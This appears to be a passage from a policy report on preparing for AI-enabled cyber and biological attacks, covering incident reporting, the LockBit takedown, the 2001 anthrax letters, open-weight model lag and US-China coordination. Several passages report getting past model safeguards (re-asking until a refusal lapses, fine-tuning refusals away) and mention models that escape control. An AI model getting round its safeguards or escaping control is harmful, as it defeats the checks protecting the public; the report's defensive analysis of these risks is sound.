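AI developers could use a reporting system like NASA's for pilots to share near-misses and testing mistakes. An engineer who accidentally left a safeguard off could tell a neutral body without first asking the company's lawyers. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, because the United States has hundreds of thousands of pilots but only a handful of frontier developers, and a description of an unusual breakout would immediately identify the company. The law would therefore have to protect people who report by limiting the use of their reports as evidence. The system would not suit suspicions about a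 user, since NASA's excludes crimes and someone may need to investigate at once.

### Nuclear operators' peer review

The American nuclear industry also learned from a failure to share a warning. In 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, and operators misread what was happening. Staff at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania had not been told the lessons of that incident when a similar valve stuck open there in March 1979, and part of the reactor's core melted.

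Nine months later the operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It circulates lessons from incidents and inspects each plant about every two years, using teams that include experienced staff from other plants. It grades the plants and keeps the grades confidential, but discusses them with the companies' chief executives. Poor grades can raise a plant's insurance costs. INPO is backed by a government regulator that can close a reactor. In 1987 the regulator shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board over its management, and the company's top two executives soon left.

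Operators accepted this scrutiny largely because another accident anywhere could have turned the public against all of them. They also seldom competed for customers at the time, so they had few trade secrets to protect from visiting engineers. Unplanned reactor shutdowns fell sharply over the next two decades, although stricter regulation also contributed. But peer review did not catch everything. In 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that acid had eaten a deep hole in the reactor's lid. Both INPO and the regulator had missed the damage.

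AI developers all fear a common disaster, but they compete fiercely, and a rival's engineer would learn a lot from a week inside their offices. Independent reviewers could take the place of rivals' engineers. Under the September accord, each company will hire its own auditor, but the auditors may not compare findings or use the same grades. A single review body that saw every developer's safeguards could notice a weakness that several developers shared. It would still need INPO's two sources of pressure, an insurer that charges more for bad results and a regulator that can act on them. Developers in the United States do not yet face such a regulator.

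### The shared database of terrorist content

Social media companies have a system closer to what AI developers need for sharing misuse patterns. In 2017 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism. When one member finds a terrorist video, it can add the video's digital fingerprint to a shared database. Other members can check whether they have the same video without exchanging the video or the poster's name. Each member decides what to do about a match.

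The database faced a hard test in March 2019, when a gunman broadcast his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in 24 hours and shared the fingerprints of more than 800 edited versions. Sharing was quick because the companies were looking for a specific video, matches were easy to check, and members did not have to agree on a common punishment. But people kept altering the video to evade the software. Civil liberties groups also object that outsiders cannot inspect the database, so one company's mistake can spread to the others unnoticed.

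Developers could share fingerprints of jailbreak texts or of files that users upload. Rewording a text changes its fingerprint, so this would catch only people who copy a known method. Coded account details, such as a payment card or telephone number, would be more useful for finding a banned user who moves to another company. The Tumbler Ridge shooter had lost accounts at both Roblox and OpenAI, and a match might have given each company a reason to examine its own records more closely.

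Wrongly banning a user would be more serious than wrongly removing a video. If six developers each wrongly banned 1,000 people a year and automatically copied one another's bans, 6,000 innocent people a year would lose access to all six services. An employee should therefore review any account that matches a shared record, and the developer that made the original ban should have to correct the record when a user wins an appeal.

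## Responding to an attack

Once an attack has begun, responders have to find out what is happening, limit the harm and stop the attacker from striking again. In a cyberattack the victim usually notices first, and its own engineers do much of the repair. In a biological attack the first sign may be a patient with a puzzling illness, days after the release.

### Recognising a cyberattack

A cyberattack can look like an ordinary fault, so it could go unnoticed for hours when many systems are failing for other reasons. In November 2026, a daylong Microsoft outage, a nationwide halt to flights and trouble at several banks came close together (Matthews, *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*). Homeland Security and intelligence officials told a House committee that routine maintenance and patching had caused the disruptions (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Security officials tell Congress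 tech outages are not malicious*). Cynthia Kaiser, a former deputy head of the FBI's cyber division, described the same period to Newsweek as a mixture of attacks and outages. She expects more of both, because companies that rush out patches have less time to test them.

Officials use a six-level scale to decide how seriously to treat an incident. It runs from zero ("white"), for an unconfirmed or trivial event, to five ("black"), for an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. The scale is part of the draft national response plan that CISA issued in December 2024. Matthews still described the plan as a draft in late November 2026, so the 2016 version is still the only official one.

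### Who does what

*United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), the Obama White House directive described earlier, sets out the roles of the FBI, CISA and the intelligence agencies. If criminals lock a water company's computers, all three start work at once, so whichever agency hears first must quickly tell the others. They also look for other victims and for organisations with the same weakness, while the company deals with its customers, lawyers and the press.

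For the most serious incidents, the agencies form a Cyber Unified Coordination Group. The White House or any two of the main agencies can call for one. The directive requires one if an attack hits infrastructure whose failure could reasonably be expected to cause a regional or national catastrophe. Companies may join. Each agency keeps control of its own people and equipment, so the group can settle disputes only by agreement.

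Responders are likely to disagree about what to do first. An engineer might want to wipe an infected machine and restart the pumps, while an FBI agent wants to copy it first because it could show where the attacker went next. The directive asks responders to balance restoring service with investigating the attack. It also says they should generally let the victim decide when to inform other companies and the public. This encourages victims to call for help, but a victim worried about its share price may keep quiet while the attacker moves on to other companies.

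The directive still appears to be in force, although four unnamed people said in December 2025 that the Trump administration planned to re-examine it (Nextgov/FCW's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy* (2025)). The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) rescinded two older cyber directives in June 2026, but not this one. That is weak evidence by itself, because the memorandum covers only military, intelligence and other national security systems. However, Matthews describes the same three roles in the draft response plan, and the government has apparently not announced a replacement.

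The offices that fill those roles have changed more than the directive itself. In August 2025, the Director of National Intelligence announced plans to cut back the cyber centre to which the directive assigns the intelligence role, and CISA has lost many of the staff who would visit a damaged plant.

### Reports from infrastructure operators

No general federal rule yet requires a power company or hospital to tell CISA about a cyberattack. Congress ordered one in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Operators will have to report a substantial attack within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. CISA estimated that its 2024 proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026).

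CISA missed the legal deadline of October 2025, and two later targets, for its final rule on reporting cyber incidents. It sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026, where it was still under review on 11 November (MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026)). *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026), written by lawyers for National Law Review, expects the rule to take effect in early 2027.

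Companies have complained about the cost and about having to report the same attack to several agencies. The rule partly reduces this duplication by exempting companies that have already reported the attack to an agency that has an information-sharing agreement with CISA. CISA will be able to subpoena companies, and the proposal would require them to keep records of an incident for two years (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026).

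A report that arrives after three days is too late to protect other victims from an attack that spreads within hours, but it can help investigators spot a slower campaign. In November, CISA redesigned its voluntary form so that victims describe an attacker's methods in standard terms. This makes it easier to recognize when the same intruder has broken into different organizations, such as a clinic in Ohio and a port in Texas. The rule might cover a large AI developer as an information technology company, but the developer would have to report break-ins to computer systems, not a customer's questions about a pathogen.

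### How police disrupted LockBit

The action against LockBit, the most active ransomware group of 2022 and 2023, shows what responders can do about an attacker with no headquarters. LockBit's core members wrote the software and ran a website where they published stolen data if a victim refused to pay. They rented these tools to nearly 200 affiliates, independent criminals who did the break-ins and kept most of each ransom. Arresting one affiliate did little to stop the others.

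In February 2024 Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI and police from several other countries targeted the infrastructure that LockBit's affiliates shared. Investigators had secretly gained access to LockBit's systems. They took down 34 servers, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and obtained about 1,000 keys for unlocking victims' files. Police in Poland and Ukraine arrested two people. The British agency then took over LockBit's website and published the group's secrets there. Affiliates who logged in were told that the police had their details. Investigators also found data belonging to victims who had paid LockBit to delete it, which gave future victims a good reason not to pay.

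LockBit had a new website within five days, but it did not recover its former position. The National Crime Agency, assessing its own operation, reported in May 2024 that the group's monthly attacks in the UK had fallen by 73% and that it had 69 active affiliates left. Chainalysis, a firm that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that payments to LockBit fell by about 79% in the second half of that year. Dmitry Khoroshev, whom American prosecutors named as LockBit's leader, remained in Russia, out of their reach. In September 2025 the group released a new version of its software, and the security firm Check Point soon linked it to new attacks. The police operation had therefore weakened LockBit for about a year and a half, during which some affiliates moved to other gangs.

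The method works best on criminals who depend on a shared service and on one another's trust. A cell that wanted to destroy a power grid would need neither a payment system nor a reputation. Affiliates of a group like LockBit could also stop relying on it if AI wrote the malicious code for them. They would then depend on the AI service, and its developer could cut off their access.

The US government wants private companies to take part in such operations. In August 2026 the White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* that it would work with vetted American firms against foreign criminal groups. *The Presidential Memo on Combating Transnational Cybercrime* (2026), an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the policy as letting companies act directly against these groups, and warns that it lacks key details.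 One vital detail is who checks for conflicts between operations. A firm that knocked a gang's server offline could cut off the access police were quietly using to collect keys.

### From a sick patient to the FBI

A hospital laboratory can identify common infections but usually cannot confirm a rare one. If a doctor suspects anthrax, the hospital sends a sample to a better-equipped laboratory in the Laboratory Response Network, usually one run by the state. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the FBI and the public health laboratories' association founded the network in 1999. The hardest samples go to the CDC or a military laboratory.

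Meanwhile, the doctor calls the local health department, whose staff look for other cases and ask what the patients have in common. If the answers suggest a deliberate release, health officials call the weapons coordinator at the nearest FBI field office. In the invented plot, the health department might learn that all five patients used the same railway station on the same morning. The FBI could then search its files for anyone nearby with a home laboratory and find the sister's call.

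Neither health investigators nor police can identify a deliberate outbreak well alone. In 1984 members of a religious commune in Oregon put salmonella in restaurant salad bars, hoping to keep voters at home during a local election. The attack made 751 people ill. Health investigators concluded that food handlers had probably spread the bacteria. The cause became clear a year later, after the commune's leader accused some of his followers and police found a matching sample of the bacteria in the commune's laboratory.

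Health officials need to learn quickly from patients who else was exposed, while the police need statements that can be used in court. The CDC and the FBI therefore train their staff to interview patients together, so that patients only have to tell their story once. They also agree on how to label and store samples, because a laboratory may ruin evidence by using up a sample or losing track of it. However, patients who fear arrest or deportation may lie about where they were if an agent is present.

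### The anthrax letters

The main test of this system in a real attack in the United States began on 2 October 2001, when a Florida hospital admitted Robert Stevens, a newspaper photo editor. Larry Bush, an infectious disease specialist, saw unusual bacteria in his spinal fluid and suspected anthrax. The state laboratory, whose staff had trained for this, helped confirm the diagnosis within two days. Stevens died on 5 October.

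The diagnosis was quick, but Stevens was not the first victim. Somebody had posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations in September, and several people in New York and New Jersey already had skin infections that their doctors had not recognised as anthrax. The attacker posted more letters to two senators a few days after the Florida diagnosis. In all, 22 people fell ill and five died.

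Official communication was confused from the start. On the day of the diagnosis, the health secretary, Tommy Thompson, said the case appeared to be isolated and mentioned that Stevens had drunk from a stream. The worst mistake was keeping the Brentwood mail centre in Washington open until 21 October. An aide to Senator Tom Daschle had opened one of the letters on 15 October, and staff in the building soon received tests and antibiotics, but health officials believed that a sealed envelope posed little danger to the people who had sorted it. Two Brentwood workers died, and many of their colleagues concluded that the government cared more about the Senate than about them. The Government Accountability Office found in 2003 that the CDC had struggled to manage the large volume of information and pass it on.

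The response was also expensive and slow to finish. Officials advised about 10,000 people to take antibiotics for 60 days, and fewer than half reported completing the course. The Senate building reopened after three months and Brentwood after 26 months.

The criminal investigation into the 2001 anthrax letters lasted more than eight years. In 2002 the Attorney General publicly called Steven Hatfill, a former Army scientist, a "person of interest". He was innocent, and the government later paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, who worked with anthrax at an Army laboratory, was responsible. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so the evidence was never tested at trial. The Justice Department closed the case in 2010. In 2011 a National Research Council panel found that the science alone could not prove where the spores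 came from. The FBI's case also rested on Ivins's late nights in the laboratory and his behaviour.

### Sensors and other early warnings

An air sensor could detect an attack before anyone feels ill, which matters with anthrax because antibiotics work best before symptoms appear. BioWatch, the Homeland Security network, has tried to do this since 2003. Staff collect filters from its samplers, usually once a day, and take them to a laboratory. A result can take up to 36 hours after a release. If it is positive, local health officials confer with the FBI and other federal agencies before deciding whether to treat anyone.

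BioWatch, the US Department of Homeland Security's air-sampling programme, has never detected an attack. GAO counted 149 positive results between 2003 and 2014, none with a known link to an attack. Most came from harmless relatives of dangerous bacteria, or from traces of dangerous ones living in the soil, rather than from laboratory errors. In September 2005 several samplers around the National Mall in Washington found signs of the bacterium that causes tularaemia on the weekend of a large protest. Federal officials took about six days to alert doctors nationally, and nobody is known to have fallen ill. In 2021 the department's inspector general reported that BioWatch could not detect nine of 14 known threat agents.

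BioWatch would probably miss an indoor release, or one in a city without samplers. GAO also found that the network lacked the kind of test evidence that would show whether it can detect an attack. Supporters can point out that there has been no attack for it to detect, but that doesn't explain the missing evidence, because detectors can be tested without one.

Homeland Security is now looking for better ways to detect biological attacks. In September 2026 its science directorate announced plans for "large investments" in biological detection, without giving a sum (FedScoop's *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (2026)). It already tests about 16 technologies at a time in boxes in the New York subway, and is considering new test sites in Austin, Miami and Seattle. It has also opened a prize competition for AI programs that identify biological threats.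 David Alexander, its senior science adviser, said that no single technology would solve the problem.

Health departments also monitor emergency-room visits, pharmacy sales, and viruses in sewage, which is cheaper. These methods detect an outbreak only after infection has begun, but they work wherever people use hospitals and sewers, and health departments need them to track influenza anyway.

Reports of livestock disease take an even longer route. The Cipher Brief describes how a farm worker who finds a dead chicken calls the company vet, who takes samples to a laboratory, which may have to send them to a national one. Researchers at Auburn University and RAND want to shorten this process with sensors in poultry houses, satellites and AI that looks for patterns. They also imagine scanning the breath of airport passengers. Even if a scanner wrongly flagged only one passenger in 1,000, an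 airport with 100,000 arrivals a day would have 100 false alarms. Monitoring chickens is much easier to justify because it doesn't delay travellers or intrude on their privacy.

### Working out who did it

Attribution means identifying who is responsible for an attack. It can stop a second release as well as lead to a trial. After a biological attack, scientists compare the agent's genetic code with samples from known laboratories, and investigators combine the result with evidence from purchases, travel and witnesses. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense finds in *Seeking the Source* (2026) that the science has improved since 2001 but that the United States is still not fully ready to identify the next attacker. According to the summary in Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the commission warns that AI could be used to design agents that existing methods cannot trace, and argues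 that AI can also help investigators keep up.

Radical Numerics, a start-up, says its model can recognise both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection. That could help a field laboratory choose a treatment, but it would not by itself reveal who engineered a pathogen. Investigators trying to identify a small group may learn more from a DNA supplier's order records.

### The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab

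The British government is setting up the AI Biosecurity Lab to use frontier models for defence. The lab will have £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from companies, according to the announcement reproduced by The St Kitts Nevis Observer. It will be an independent non-profit, and will begin by working to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. Its partners include the UK Health Security Agency, the animal health agency and the defence laboratory that runs Porton Down.

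Up to £200 million of the £300 million total is not cash. OpenAI's £100 million consists of computing, model credits and access to its models, and Anthropic's contribution, of up to £100 million, consists of credits, access and technical support. These could be very useful to scientists, but they cannot buy equipment or pay medical staff, and the companies set the price of their own credits. The lab is also a research organisation, so the health agency will still have to handle hospitals' reports of unusual cases.

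### Practising the response

Governments can use exercises to find gaps cheaply before an attacker does. In 2025 RAND described a tabletop exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a wave of AI-enabled cyberattacks of unknown origin. They found it hard to choose a response without knowing whether a foreign state, a criminal group or an AI system acting on its own was responsible. RAND concluded that the government needed faster analysis of such attacks, sturdier infrastructure, and plans and lines of communication prepared in advance.

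A tabletop exercise cannot show how long engineers would take to restart a power station, and the players knew that nobody would die. The finding about attribution is still believable, because retaliating against a country makes no sense if the attacker is a small group acting alone. An AI developer might be able to tell whether a country or a small group was responsible.

### What responders need from an AI developer

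An AI developer's records could help in the first hours of a cyberattack or a biological attack. In a cyberattack, they might show which networks the attacker has reached. Doctors responding to a biological attack might learn from the attacker's conversations with the model which agent he tried to make, before laboratory results are available.

| Need | Use in the first hours | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
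| A named contact at any hour, with authority to act | Avoids a general inquiry desk | Impostors may call too |
| Preserved logs, including the model's replies | Show methods, targets and any second plan | Users delete conversations |
| A search for related accounts | May reveal accomplices or other victims | Innocent people use similar words |
| Power to restrict a feature | Stops an attack that is still running | Defenders may need the same feature |

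If the Stored Communications Act covers a chatbot, an agency can require the developer to keep a user's records for 90 days while the agency seeks a warrant, and can renew the demand once. The agency has to act quickly, because OpenAI normally erases a conversation within 30 days after the user deletes it. The Act's emergency exception is easier to meet after an attack than while the attack is being planned, because people are already ill or a hospital's systems have failed.

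The contact has to be able to tell a real request from a fake one. In 2021 criminals used hacked police e-mail accounts to send Apple and Meta emergency requests for customers' details, and both companies handed some over. A developer and the FBI should therefore exchange telephone numbers in advance and call back to confirm a request before releasing anything.

A request to restrict a feature is the hardest kind to settle during a crisis. Suppose an attacker is using a model's ability to run commands on other computers. The developer could close the attacker's accounts, block that method, or switch the ability off for everyone. Switching it off is the surest option, but it might also disable a tool that a hospital is using to repair its network. The June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed how blunt an improvised restriction can be. Developers and officials could agree beforehand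 to start with the narrowest measure likely to work, exempt known defenders, and review the decision every 24 hours. The developer would make the change itself, because no American agency has a clear general power to order it.

In a large cyberattack, officials could bring the AI developer into the Cyber Unified Coordination Group, which may already include companies. The response to a biological attack has no established place for the developer. The weapons coordinator at the FBI field office nearest each developer could address this by arranging a joint exercise with the CDC in which the company must find and hand over a fictional user's records by the end of the day.

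## Open-weight models and coordination between countries

The developer of an open-weight model has no user records to hand over in an emergency. The model's files also cross borders easily, so a country that regulates its own AI developers strictly can still face an attacker who downloaded a model made elsewhere.

### What fails and what survives

| Measure | If a plotter runs the model himself |
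|---|---|
| Monitoring, bans and referrals | Fail, because the developer sees no conversations and there is no account to close |
| Withdrawing the model | Fails, because existing copies keep working |
| Refusals trained into the model | Weak, because users can remove them |
| Synthesis screening | Works as before |
| Patching software | Works as before |
| Ordinary policing | Works, but police must seize the computer to read the conversations |
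| Outbreak detection | Works as before |

In the hypothetical plot, the police would not have the chatbot conversations, but they would still have the DNA order and the sister's call. By the earlier calculation, the chance that the brother was planning an attack would then be about 1 in 100 instead of about 1 in 2.

Users can cheaply remove a model's refusals by training it further on new examples. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that people can also weaken refusals by accident while adapting a model for harmless work. Licence terms are hard to enforce. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the Chinese military allegedly used Meta's models.

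Running the largest models at home is difficult, however. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Even stored at half a byte each, they would fill 1,400 gigabytes of memory, more than forty times what a top graphics card for home users holds. To run such a model, most people would have to rent computers from a cloud company, which would know who paid but would not normally read what they typed. Smaller models fit on one machine, and they are improving too.

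### How far open models lag

The lag is the time between the release of a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private, and the release of an open-weight model that performs about as well. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate of 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later used other organisations' data to estimate a lag of 4 to 8 months for general capabilities.

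In July 2026, UK AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on cyber tasks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. The institute gave two Chinese models 70 short tasks and let them attack its simulated networks. On the short tasks, the better model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier. On the 32-step company network, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier.

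Safeguards barely slowed these tests. The other model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused a task, but the testers got past its refusals by asking again. A full attempt on the company network cost about $85 with the closed model Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek did not get as far.

The lag also depends on what the testers count. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together the same month. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), a draft paper from the University of Surrey, reports that the model completed the whole company network once in ten attempts. Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to do so only three months earlier. But Kimi K3 completed 17 steps on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models. On a separate test of 41 flaws in the Chrome browser, it never gained full control, while the best closed models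 did so on about twenty. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* adds that Kimi K3's safeguards blocked none of this work.

UK AISI warns that its cyber results don't show how far open-weight models lag in other fields. A developer might leave texts about pathogens out of the training data, which could make an open-weight model weaker in biology than its general ability suggests, while somebody with the right data could train it to be stronger. Reflection's planning study of novices, described earlier, included Kimi K3 but was too small to establish the lag in biology. UK AISI also doesn't claim that open-weight models will match, within the same lag, the large jump that Mythos Preview made in April.

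### What defenders can do with the interval

During the lag, defenders can find and repair flaws with the best closed models, as Project Glasswing's members do. Installing the repairs in time is harder. Suppose a closed model finds a batch of flaws on its release day and software makers need two months to write the patches. Suppose also that each month after that, offices patch half of their remaining vulnerable machines, but hospitals and factories patch only a tenth because they can't easily stop their equipment.

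| Lag before a comparable open-weight model | Office machines still vulnerable | Hospital and factory machines still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | less than 1% | 43% |
| 7 months | 3% | 59% |
| 4 months | 25% | 81% |

With these invented figures, a shorter lag matters a great deal even to offices, and no lag in the measured range is long enough for the hospitals to patch in time. Operators that cannot patch in time can take a machine off the internet, restrict who may log in to it, or monitor it more closely. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the AI-assisted intrusions seen so far exploited familiar weaknesses such as default passwords and unpatched systems, so operators can start fixing these without waiting for an AI model to find new ones.

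Defenders also have less time than the full interval, because an attacker can jailbreak the closed model from its first day, and a better model may find new flaws before operators have dealt with the last batch. Governments work even more slowly in biology. The American DNA screening policy takes eleven months to come fully into force, which is longer than the measured lag on cyber tasks.

A standing incident team for open-weight models could help defenders use the time better. The institute that runs CERT/CC has had an AI security incident team since 2023, which could take on part of the job. The standing team would test each major release within days and tell software makers, hospitals and DNA suppliers what the model can do. It could also ask websites that distribute models to remove versions advertised as lacking safeguards. That would make those versions harder to find, but anyone who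 already had a copy could keep it.

### Do open models help defenders too?

On 24 July 2026, companies including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and IBM published a joint statement defending open-weight models. They argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the leading closed-model developers did not sign the statement as first published.

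The case for open weights is strongest for organisations with sensitive data. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own network without sending patient records to a developer, and no outsider can switch the model off during a repair. Researchers also need access to model weights for some safety work.

However, some of the best evidence of AI helping defenders comes from closed models. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that was known only to attackers, and Google had it fixed before they used it. Small organisations may also lack the staff to run any model well, so free access would help a skilled attacker more than a village water company. The signatories also have commercial interests, since Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on and closed developers compete with them.

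Özcan and colleagues propose that developers publish a model's files only after tests show that its dangers are manageable. Otherwise, developers could offer limited access. This is sensible because a developer who withholds the files can publish them later but cannot take them back once they are public. However, one company may publish a model that another would withhold, so the approach would work only if developers in several countries followed it.

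### What the weapons treaties require

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, bans its members from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Article IV also requires them to prohibit and prevent such work on their territory, including work by private groups. But the convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history after joining it.

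Members spent years negotiating a system of declarations and visits. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, saying it would not catch cheats and would expose the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories. O'Hanlon, who contributed to the Brookings collection with Chan, explains that biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive buildings that make nuclear arms control easier.

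Members of the Biological Weapons Convention started a new working group after a conference in 2022. In December 2024 the group failed to agree even on two modest steps, creating a body to review scientific advances and another to promote cooperation. In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention with an AI verification system, but he did not explain how it would work. AI could compare research papers, trade records and satellite images to pick out suspicious sites, but governments would still have to supply much of the data and let somebody check the results.

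Even a good verification system would do little to help governments find a small group, because inspectors visit places that governments already know about. It would help most after an attack, when evidence about state laboratories could help investigators decide whether a government was responsible.

UN Security Council Resolution 1540 deals with small groups more directly. The council adopted it in 2004, soon after a network run by the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan was exposed for selling nuclear technology. It requires every state to ban non-state actors from making or acquiring nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and to control related materials through secure storage, border checks and export rules. The resolution binds even states that never joined the convention, but the committee that oversees it mostly reviews states' reports and arranges help, and it cannot punish a country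 whose laws are weak.

The resolution's controls cover materials and also any technology included in a treaty or a national control list, so a government could bring a dangerous AI model's files under them by adding the files to its list. In January 2025 the Biden administration adopted export controls on the files of the most powerful closed models, but the Trump administration rescinded them in May, before the main duties took effect. Controlling open-weight files would be much harder, because a border check cannot stop a download. The resolution is more useful for biological materials, particularly where a country's DNA suppliers are not required to screen.

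### Testing together and sharing access

Britain, the United States, Japan, Singapore, the European Union and five others launched a network in November 2024 to compare methods of testing AI models. China is not a member, and the network cannot order developers to do anything. In joint exercises, members have run the same tests on the same models in several languages and found that small differences in method easily change the results.

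UK AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 a week after Moonshot announced the model, early enough to warn defenders before most attackers could have used it. The details of a similar assessment for biology would have to stay confidential.

Allied access to restricted models is less secure. The American order of June 2026 against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered all foreigners, so it presumably shut out British government testers too. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning, and that the French president said Europe could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

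This can weaken the United States too. A Dutch port or a Canadian power company that cannot use the best model may fail to fix flaws that later disrupt American trade or electricity. It may also turn to an open-weight model, quite possibly a Chinese one, because no foreign government can switch off a downloaded copy. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend negotiated guarantees of access. These would be more credible if they named in advance the defenders they cover and required notice before access is withdrawn, except in emergencies.

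### The American and Chinese incident channel

In September 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and to continue a dialogue on AI. The White House said the two countries would meet for the dialogue by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

The two governments had already held a first round of AI talks that month as part of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the round. An earlier official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, had produced nothing substantial.

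Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement.

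The next round of the formal dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. It is unclear whether that round took place.

The channel's basic rules also seemed unsettled before the summit. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked what counts as an incident and who would represent each side on the channel. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, said in October that the two sides still had to decide which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side failed to report. Its examples were models that escape or go out of control, so a person using a model to plan an attack might not count as an incident.

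### Common enemies and distrust

Chan argues that both countries want to stop small groups from attacking their infrastructure or spreading disease. If only one of them restricts its models, attackers can use the other's. He suggests that the two countries agree on common limits on what models will do, set up an emergency line, and share information about people who have tried to misuse AI.

An emergency line would be useful if, for example, criminals in a third country rented servers in Shanghai and used a Chinese model to attack the Texas power grid. The first evidence would point to China. After a call, Chinese officials could seize the servers and hand over their records. Those records would be better evidence than a denial, since a guilty government would also deny involvement.

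Sharing information about software flaws is much riskier. The United States and China break into each other's networks, and either could use an unrepaired flaw to do so. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours, and Western researchers believe its intelligence services see the reports. The United States also keeps some flaws secret for spying, and the exploit used in the WannaCry attack is widely thought to have come from the NSA. An American official would therefore be reckless to send Beijing a list of unrepaired flaws in power stations, and a Chinese official would have the same reason not to send one to Washington.

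Recent events have added to the distrust, including the espionage campaign that Anthropic blamed on a Chinese state-sponsored group. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent on "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks. The Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting.

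If countries share suspects' names, a government could label a dissident a terrorist and ask for his chatbot conversations. Officials could instead describe a method without naming anyone, but a detailed description of how someone got past a model's safeguards could also help a spy.

Qi Haotian, one of the Chinese contributors to the Brookings collection, recommends small, specific steps that build trust through use. The easiest would be for the two governments to confirm or deny responsibility for an attack in progress, with supporting records, and to warn each other of unusual outbreaks. They could also press their companies to install patches that are already public, which reveals no new flaw. Reporting an unpublished flaw directly to the software's maker, wherever it is based, is safer than passing it between governments.

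Even a reliable channel between the United States and China would leave out most of the countries where an attacker might live or rent a server. Zheng, another Chinese contributor, therefore wants the two governments to bring wider agreements to the United Nations. Many poorer countries would also need trained investigators and working laboratories before they could act on a warning.
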